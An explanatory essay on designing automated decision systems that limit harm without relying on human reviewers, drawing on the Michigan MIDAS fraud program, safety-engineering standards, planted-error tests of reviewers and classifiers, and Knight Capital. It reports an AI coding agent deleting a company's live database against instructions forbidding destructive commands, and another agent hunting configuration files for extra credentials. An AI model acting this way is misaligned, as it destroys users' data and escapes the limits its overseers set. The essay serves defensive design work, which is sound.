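# Designing automated decision systems that do not depend on a person catching errors

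## What it means to rely on a reviewer, and what the alternatives are

An automated decision is a decision or action that a computer system produces and that takes effect unless something stops it. For example, a benefits program cuts off a payment, an infusion pump delivers a dose, or a trading program sends an order. All such systems are sometimes wrong, and a common protection is human review, in which a person examines a decision before or after it takes effect and can change it. Lawyers and policymakers often call this person the "human in the loop". A safeguard is any part of the design that prevents a wrong decision, stops it, or limits its harm. Human review is one safeguard, and many others work without a person watching.

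### One decision from input to effect

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. The program flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to a mailbox they often did not check, charged them with fraud and, if they did not answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these automated findings were wrong. When a person did review the case, 44% of the fraud findings were still wrong. Review may not explain the whole difference, since the cases that reached a person may have differed from the rest. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

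That remedy adds one safeguard, but a decision of this kind passes through at least six points where a designer could prevent, stop or undo an error. The examples below illustrate these points and do not describe features of MIDAS.

| Point in the decision | Safeguard available there | Example for a fraud accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Records arrive | A check on the input | Hold the case if the employer's and the claimant's records cover different weeks |
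| The system works out an answer | Abstention: the system declines to decide a case because its estimated chance of error is too high | Make no finding if an honest mistake would explain the records equally well |
| The answer comes out | A hard limit, which the person operating the system cannot override, or a soft warning, which the operator can dismiss before going on | Cap the sum that one finding can claim back |
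| The system fails or cannot decide | A fail-safe default: the state or outcome, chosen in advance as least harmful, that the system then adopts | Treat silence from the claimant as an open case and take no money |
| The decision is about to take effect | An automatic override: a simple, separately built mechanism that takes control when the main system or its operator is about to cross a safety boundary | Halt all wage deductions if the week's findings pass a preset number |
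| The decision has taken effect | Reversal | Refund the money and clear the record |

A reviewer can work at almost any of these points. The default in MIDAS was the opposite of fail-safe, because an unanswered questionnaire led to the most harmful outcome available.

A safeguard's effect depends largely on when it acts. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which often detects and repairs them later. Repair can be enough when errors are easy to reverse, as when a bank discovers a fraudulent transaction soon enough to cancel it. Michigan eventually reversed 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, according to a 2017 Associated Press headline that Crootof and colleagues cite, but a refund would not restore a home that a claimant had lost in the meantime.

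A few quantities are useful for comparing safeguards. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer or an automatic check stops. A false block is a correct decision or action that a safeguard stops. A safeguard that stops everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless, because it also blocks every correct decision. The risk reduction factor is the number of wrong decisions without the safeguard divided by the number with it. For a catch rate *c*, the factor is 1/(1 − *c*), so it is 10 when *c* is 90% and 100 when *c* is 99%.

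Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring supervision as coverage times detection times remediation. Suppose a reviewer sees half of all decisions, recognises 60% of the wrong ones among them and corrects 80% of those in time. The product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%, and the risk reduction factor is about 1.3. Even a diligent reviewer can score this low if they never see most decisions.

A second safeguard helps less than it seems to if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. For example, a caseworker who checks an automated fraud finding against the same faulty wage record that produced it will probably confirm the mistake.

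### Why people miss rare errors

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the habit of accepting a machine's answer over other evidence. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having contrary evidence. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In research that Green cites, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were.

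Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, even very experienced radiologists' correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a simulated AI suggestion was wrong. The suggestion was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a properly working system would be, so the experiment does not show how people behave when errors are rare. They may do worse, because over-reliance is most pronounced under time pressure and where the system has usually been right, according to *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision software. Clinicians also tend to take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

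It is less certain whether warning people about AI errors helps. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* claims a benefit in its title. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* summarises chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Green interprets the older literature as showing that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

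Declining vigilance is a separate problem that affects even people who do not trust the machine. Drawing on laboratory studies from 1950 onwards, Bainbridge (1983) reported in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the system instead, and then asked who would notice if the alarm broke. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. These studies concern watching displays, and a caseworker who reads one file after another has a more active job, so the half-hour figure does not directly apply.

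Bainbridge studied process industries such as chemical plants, where designers regarded operators as unreliable and automated whatever they could. She argued that this left operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that designers could not think how to automate, and with little support for doing them. Usually these tasks were monitoring the system and taking over when it failed.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. Without practice, operators become clumsier at manual control and forget some of what they know about the plant. They also need a picture of what the process is currently doing, and manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one. A sudden failure leaves no time for this. A takeover usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, so it requires a more skilled operator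 than average, but disuse has made the operator less skilled.

Bainbridge called it an impossible task for a person to monitor a computer that a company installed because it decides faster, and on more factors, than a person can. The person cannot check the computer's decisions one by one as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place, it is hard to say on what basis the person could judge them.

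Her paper is an argument supported by scattered studies and gives no error rates, but its design advice is concrete. She advised that a system should shut itself down where shutdown is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

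Designers also make errors, which Bainbridge counted as a major source of operating problems. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend to training, procedures and design itself her idea that a solution can enlarge the problem. A design without a reviewer depends on the people who specified it, and somebody has to test their work.

### Policies that require a reviewer anyway

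Governments have mostly chosen to rely on human reviewers. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts on human oversight of public-sector algorithms and sorted them into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen stress that an official keeps the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and ten of those concern American risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

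Green first objects that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. An official who approves everything still satisfies the wording of a rule against decisions by machine alone. Officials who are given discretion do disagree with the algorithm, but often wrongly. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. Policies that call for meaningful input suggest explanations and transparency as aids, but in some experiments explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations and transparency made model errors harder to detect.

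His second objection is that promising a reviewer gives agencies and the public a false sense of security about a system they might otherwise reject, and shifts the blame for its failures to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

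Some evidence supports human review. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also expects some gains from measures such as having people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. He opposes simply removing the reviewer, and would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed review works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm. His first objection is the stronger of the two for a designer, because a designer can test whether reviewers catch the errors of the system at hand.

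### The order of preference in safety engineering

ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, sets out a three-step method for designers. They first remove the hazard or reduce it through the design itself. They then add guards and protective devices for what remains. They use warnings, signs and instructions only as the last step. The steps come in this order because, as ISO (2003) explained in an earlier edition, measures built into a machine are likely to stay effective, whereas even well-designed guards may fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions.

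A household paper shredder shows all three steps. Its slot is too narrow for a finger, a switch cuts the power when someone lifts the head off the bin, and a sticker warns owners to keep children away. The sticker matters least, and even a very good one would not make up for a wide slot.

The standard is still being revised. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft that failed a vote in October 2025, keeps the three steps in the same order and states that measures taken at the design stage are usually more effective than those left to the user. It bases this claim on experience and gives no comparative figures. A further draft went out for public comment, with a deadline of 14 September 2026.

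In the Michigan case, the first step would have been to build a program that could open an investigation but could not deduct money from wages. The second would have been to block any deduction without proof that the claimant had received the questionnaire. The third step is to give people instructions, such as telling caseworkers to look out for false accusations. A reviewer who has only instructions and a screen is therefore one of the weaker protections in this order, yet many automated systems rely mainly on such a reviewer.

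The comparison with ISO 12100, which covers physical injury from machines, has a limit. A shredder can work without a slot wide enough for fingers, but an agency that recovers overpayments must at some point have the power to take money back. Designers of such systems can often reduce or delay the hazard, but they can less often remove it.

### What a reviewer is for

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues list nine, including slowing a process down and preserving jobs, and complain that policymakers rarely say which one they mean. The purposes that matter most for design are catching errors, hearing the affected person, and carrying responsibility.

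Hearing someone means letting them tell their side, giving them reasons, and treating them as more than a data record. An accurate system can do none of these things. One study cited by Crootof and colleagues found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although they cared far more about where the data came from than about who or what made the decision.

Responsibility requires someone who can answer for the outcome, and Crootof and colleagues argue that a reviewer can fairly do so only with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the reviewer becomes what M.C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and those who built it. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The display that showed which station was steering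 used type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

Design can replace a reviewer far more readily for the first purpose than for the other two. A program can compare records, refuse an impossible dose or hold back a payment, and engineers can measure how often it succeeds. But a program cannot answer to a court, and better input checks do not give a claimant a hearing. Where the law gives people a right to human involvement, the agency needs a person whatever the error rate.

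A reviewer is hard to replace even for catching errors when nobody foresaw the error. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can see why. A designer can add a question about transfusions to the form, but only once somebody has thought of it. More generally, Manheim and Homewood write that automatic control suffices without a person only if its designers have formally described all the relevant situations in which its limits must apply. Engineers routinely do this for a fuel injector. For a benefits claim, they can do it for some errors, such as an impossible date or a duplicated wage record, but much less well for the circumstances of a claimant's life.

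## Setting a reliability target and measuring what reviewers catch

Before choosing safeguards, a designer needs to know how many wrong decisions the system would produce without them and how many the organisation will tolerate. Suppose an agency issues 100,000 decisions a year telling people to repay overpayments. Two per cent of them, or 2,000, are wrong, and the agency tolerates 20. Its safeguards must stop 99% of the wrong decisions, which is a risk reduction factor of 2,000/20, or 100.

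| Reviewer's catch rate | Wrong decisions that still take effect | Reviewer's risk reduction factor | Factor still needed from other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,700 | 1.2 | 85 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2 | 50 |
| 90% | 200 | 10 | 10 |

Even a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten leaves ten times as many as the agency tolerates.

The agency has to choose the figure of 20 based on how much a wrong decision harms the person who receives it, and it may want a stricter figure for deductions from wages than for letters that people can dispute. It can measure the 2% by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answers. If they find 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the true rate plausibly lies between 1.3% and 3.1%, and the factor the agency needs lies between about 65 and 155.

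The target should also limit how many correct decisions the safeguard stops. Suppose a safeguard catches 90% of the 2,000 wrong decisions but also stops 5% of the 98,000 correct ones. It stops 1,800 wrong decisions and 4,900 correct ones, so the agency has to deal with 6,700 stopped decisions, nearly three in four of which were correct.

### How process engineers do the same sum

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries call this arithmetic layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous event would start, then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. For a reviewer, this probability is one minus the catch rate.

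Suppose a tank would overfill once in 10 years. An operator who responds to an alarm fails one time in 10, so the overfill gets past the operator once in 100 years. A relief system that fails one time in 100 reduces this to once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates one such accident in 500,000 years, it must still reduce the frequency by a factor of 50, and it would usually install an automatic shutdown to do so.

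IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades such equipment by safety integrity level, or SIL. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives these bands for equipment that acts on demand:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
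| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The agency's factor of 100 is at the top edge of SIL 1, the lowest level, but the comparison is only rough. Engineers use a probability of failure per demand for equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, and a failure rate per hour for equipment that acts more often. The agency's safeguards would face 2,000 wrong decisions a year, so the agency can't claim to meet the standard, though it can still use the multiplication.

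Engineers give little credit to a person when they estimate a system's reliability. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that an operator of a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in 10. It accepts that exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, with continued monitoring of all three, may reduce this to one time in 100, but no lower.

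HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and its operator as a low-integrity safeguard if the company claims that they reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims more must treat the whole arrangement, including the person, as a safety instrumented system under the British edition of IEC 61511. According to an industry guide that HSE cites, the alarm should then be independent of the normal plant control system and stay on view, with top priority, for as long as it is active. The operator needs training in a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. The guide also requires the company to state the operator's workload and performance, and verify both.

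Independence is hard to achieve with people. Slides by the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, list ordinary situations that break the rules of the analysis. The operator may rely on a sensor belonging to the control system that has just failed, or may have other demands on their time. In either case, an engineer can't simply multiply the operator's failure probability by the other failure probabilities.

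A caseworker who reviews overpayment decisions meets few of these conditions. A plant operator has to respond to an alarm, but a caseworker first has to notice the error among thousands of files that look alike. The usual credit of 10 is therefore generous here, and the agency should not assume it without a test.

### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

Airports continually test their baggage screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener flags it, and then reveals that it was a test. The method works because the tester knows the right answer for every planted image, which nobody knows for an ordinary bag.

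The agency could likewise slip invented cases, each with a known mistake, into a caseworker's normal queue. Its software must cancel any planted decision that the caseworker approves, so that nobody receives a false demand. The planted mistakes should resemble those the system makes, including subtle ones, and should appear throughout the working day. They should also be rare, because a caseworker who finds a mistake in every fifth file will probably look harder than one who finds one in every fiftieth.

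Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 30 of 200 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 21%. Showing with 95% confidence that a check catches at least 99% of errors takes a larger test, with about 300 planted errors and no misses.

Planting errors tests reviewers only on the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, experienced staff can take a random sample of the cases that reviewers approved and decide them again.

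An approval rate is much easier to collect than the share of errors reviewers catch, but it is weak evidence that they catch any. If 2,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of the decisions. A reviewer who rejects 2% at random also approves 98%, but catches only about 40 of the 2,000 errors.

This problem arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves and often ask their user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic suspects that many of them click reflexively but grants that most requests are probably safe, and the approval rate is consistent with either explanation.

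Interviews and surveys give some reason for the suspicion. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests, and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than others. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

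Approval requests can also give people too little information to judge the action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and file systems, user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

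### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published a planted-error test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

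The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, a separate program that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' risk reduction factor was therefore about 1.2 and the classifier's about 9, both far below what the agency would need.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare testers who saw it early with different testers who saw it late.

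The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and missed only 6 that the tester blocked. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

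The experiment has serious limits. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and a developer guarding a real project might pay more attention. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were obviously dangerous, both of which probably helped them catch more. Anthropic was testing its own product and announced the result while making that product the default. It gives no false-block rate for the experiment, so the 89% is hard to judge.

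Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users mostly choose their own setting and may choose manual approval for different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises people to review for themselves any high-stakes changes the agent makes to live systems.

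The same users who reject 3% of single permission requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so people who approve almost every command don't approve everything. Some of these rejections may not be caught errors, because users may reject a sound plan out of preference. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands. They arrive less often too, and users can compare them with what they wanted, which they know better than the agent does.

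### People checking an agent's finished work

In other recent tests, people had more time and a more interesting job than approving commands. They caught more errors but still missed about half.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. In two others, a defect made the checks fail visibly, and in the last two the code was correct. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

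Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have identified most of the failures. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so the difference does not prove that slower checking would have found more.

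Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants also resolved more of the defects in the second round (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their first three solutions performed. Practice may explain part of this improvement, but the improvement still suggests that reviewers should be told about the errors they miss, as airport screeners are.

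A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an obvious remedy, a better display, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites for its user and lists each step it takes. In a first study, twelve people used it for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had made up an estimate for a child's ticket because it could not find the price. Three participants noticed,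 but none of them reached the right figure.

The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, with either the old display or the new one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but the published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The whole gain came from false blocks (correct answers rejected), which fell from two to none.

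People found errors somewhat faster with the new interface, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that green check marks may have reassured them, since the interface ticked off a requirement whenever the agent claimed to have met it. With twelve participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in the catch rate. It still shows why designers should measure wrong and correct decisions separately, because overall accuracy mixes the two.

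Errors were more common in both tests than they are at the agency, which probably makes reviewers look better at catching them. A third of the programming tasks and half of the browsing answers contained an error that no alarm revealed, whereas only one in 50 of the agency's decisions is wrong.

### Adding more reviewers

An organisation that doesn't trust a single reviewer to catch enough errors often adds a second. If two people each caught 90% of errors independently, together they would miss only one error in 100, which is the rate the agency needs. Hospitals use this reasoning when they require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them.

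Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a second check for 3,563 of these doses. In 92.5% of those cases, the first nurse shared information that could sway the second, for example by reading out the calculated dose. The second nurse checked independently in only 1%.

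Where the rules required a double-check, the researchers found no clear link between doing one and making fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where a check was optional and nurses chose to do one, the odds were 29% lower. Nurses may have been more attentive when they had decided that a dose needed checking, but those doses may also have differed in other ways. Checks took an average of 6.4 minutes. The study provides very little evidence about truly independent checks, because the researchers observed so few of them.

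Three people at Citibank approved a payment in August 2020, and all three made the same mistake. The bank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. To keep the loan's principal inside the bank, staff had to set three fields on the payment screen, but they set only one. The person who entered the payment, the person who checked it and the senior manager who approved it all believed that one was enough, so the bank sent out almost $900 million of its own money. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank needed a 2022 appeal ruling to establish its claim to the money.

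If each approver had independently caught 90% of such mistakes, the three together would have missed only one in 1,000. One payment can't establish the true rate, but it does show a common-cause failure, because all three people misunderstood the screen in the same way. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have agreed with them. A program that compared the outgoing sum with the interest due would not have relied on anyone's understanding of the screen.

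### Where review works

People catch more errors when they have fewer cases to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that referring too many actions to them can reduce safety. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. The result comes from a model, but it agrees with the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers.

Careful review also takes time, which limits how many cases an organisation can send to reviewers. At 10.8 minutes each, reviewing all of the agency's 100,000 decisions would take 18,000 hours a year, or about eleven full-time staff. Reviewing 2,000 selected cases would take 360 hours, but that helps only if they include the incorrect decisions, and finding those is a separate design problem.

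Above all, reviewers need information that the system lacked. A caseworker who phones the claimant, for example, may learn that the employer reported the wrong week. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that review is nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

Involving people before errors occur can help. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 48 people supervising an agent on live websites under four strategies. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but people's ability to correct such actions once they were visible did not improve to the same degree. In this study, people improved the result mostly by shaping what the agent set out to do.

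The catch rates of 14%, 39% and 54% in the 2026 tests correspond to risk reduction factors between 1.2 and 2.2. None of the tests involved caseworkers, so the agency's own staff might do better or worse. Until the agency plants errors and counts how many its reviewers catch, it has little reason to credit them with a factor above 2, which leaves the rest of the design to provide a factor of 50.

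## Limiting the damage one wrong decision can do

A limit on damage works even when nobody has predicted the error. A check on wage records catches only faulty wage records, but a program that has no means of deducting money from wages cannot deduct it wrongly, whatever goes wrong inside it. Designers should therefore set such limits before looking for particular errors.

A simple product gives the worst case:

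Worst-case harm = harm per decision × decisions per day × days until something stops the system

The agency in the earlier example issues 100,000 repayment decisions a year, or about 400 per working day. Suppose a faulty update makes all of them wrong, the average demand is $500, and nothing stops the system for 20 working days. The agency would demand $4 million from people who do not owe it. Halving the number of decisions per day, the average demand, or the number of days would halve that total. A designer can reduce the harm per decision by restricting what the system may decide and what it can access, or by making its actions reversible. Rate limits reduce the number of decisions per day, and automatic halts reduce the number of days the fault continues.

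### Which decisions the system may take

Software that handles benefit claims might approve some by itself and pass the rest to a caseworker, without being able to refuse any. A wrong approval costs the agency money, which it can budget for, whereas a wrong refusal could leave someone unable to pay rent. Referral to a caseworker protects claimants only if the caseworker decides the case afresh. If the file arrives marked "probable refusal", the caseworker may simply agree, and the software will in effect have refused the claim. Software that can only approve claims also attracts fraud, so it needs a cap on daily payouts.

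The same approach helps when someone is trying to fool the system. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, considers a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An attacker could feed it misleading examples until it banned accounts of the attacker's choosing. Among other protections, Manheim suggests limiting which types of account the program may suspend without human review, so that it cannot automatically suspend any other type, however badly the attacker has skewed its decisions.

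Claude Code, the coding agent in the planted-error test, sorts its actions into three tiers by the harm they could do, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent may always read and search files. It may also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, go to the automatic classifier. The sorting is imperfect because an edit that is harmless in itself can do damage once somebody runs the edited program.

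The agency could let its program open a case, draft a demand or cancel a debt, but not take money. Claimants could then object before they lost anything, but only if they had seen the demand.

### What the system can reach

Telling a system not to do something has little effect if it is still able to do it. Engineers therefore follow the principle of least privilege, giving each program only the access its task requires. A deletion in April 2026 shows what can happen when a program has more access than it needs.

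On 24 April (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*), an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential failed to match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, although its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that one command removed the database and the volume's backups and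 caused a 30-hour outage.

The agent had found an access token, a stored password for programs, on the user's machine. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and environment. The token the agent found covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. A token for the staging environment alone could not have deleted the live data.

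Narrower tokens would not have solved every version of the problem, because an organisation can apply least privilege only as finely as its suppliers' permissions allow. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out that even Railway's narrowest token could do anything within its environment. A script that needed to change a web address setting in the live system would hold a token that could also delete the live data.

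Anthropic's internal incident log includes a similar case, in which an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Designers should assume that an agent can use any credential it can read, including those nobody meant it to have. They should keep credentials for live systems off the machine where the agent works.

Isolation limits the damage further by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the files and network connections it needs. The agent then can't reach a stray token elsewhere on the machine. In incidents at AI laboratories in 2026, isolation failed when people had misconfigured it. Engineers can look for such mistakes by running a harmless program inside the sandbox that tries to reach forbidden files and addresses, and repeating the test after every configuration change.

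These methods also apply to systems that do not use AI agents. The agency's decision program could use a database account that lets it write draft demands but not contact an employer's payroll office. A second, much simpler program with its own credential would send the deductions and enforce the limits on them. A fault in the first program could then produce any number of bad drafts, but it could not change the limits.

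### How fast it can act: Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software error caused the US broker Knight Capital to build up share positions in 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, describes the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

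Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. To take part in a New York Stock Exchange program that began that day, Knight needed new code on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician failed to install it on one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg, so when orders for the new program arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

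Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the function. As a result, the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. From 212 customer orders, it generated over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

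People had several chances to catch this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that a large position was building up. The screen raised no alarms, did not show the limit for each account, and lagged when trading was heavy.

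The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The final positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a stop that took a full minute would have avoided nearly all of it. The trading may have been uneven, but these margins are wide enough that this hardly matters. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

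An automatic stop would not have needed any information about Power Peg or the missed server. The SEC noted that another possible control was also missing, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The router sent millions of orders in response to 212 incoming ones.

Knight had responded much more narrowly to an earlier error. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line to a checklist. These changes made the same accident less likely but did not limit how much Knight could lose through any other system.

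A hard stop at $2 million might also have halted legitimate trading, because the account temporarily held positions from several sources and could have exceeded the limit on a busy day. Knight would have had to study the account's normal range before choosing a limit.

### The market access rule

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates or exceed sensible limits on price or size. The broker must keep its financial controls under its direct and exclusive control. Each year, it must review the whole system, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

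The threshold applies to the broker's total position, which matters because a faulty system can do enormous damage through small orders that each look normal. The controls must also act before the order reaches the exchange, whereas Knight's monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades were made.

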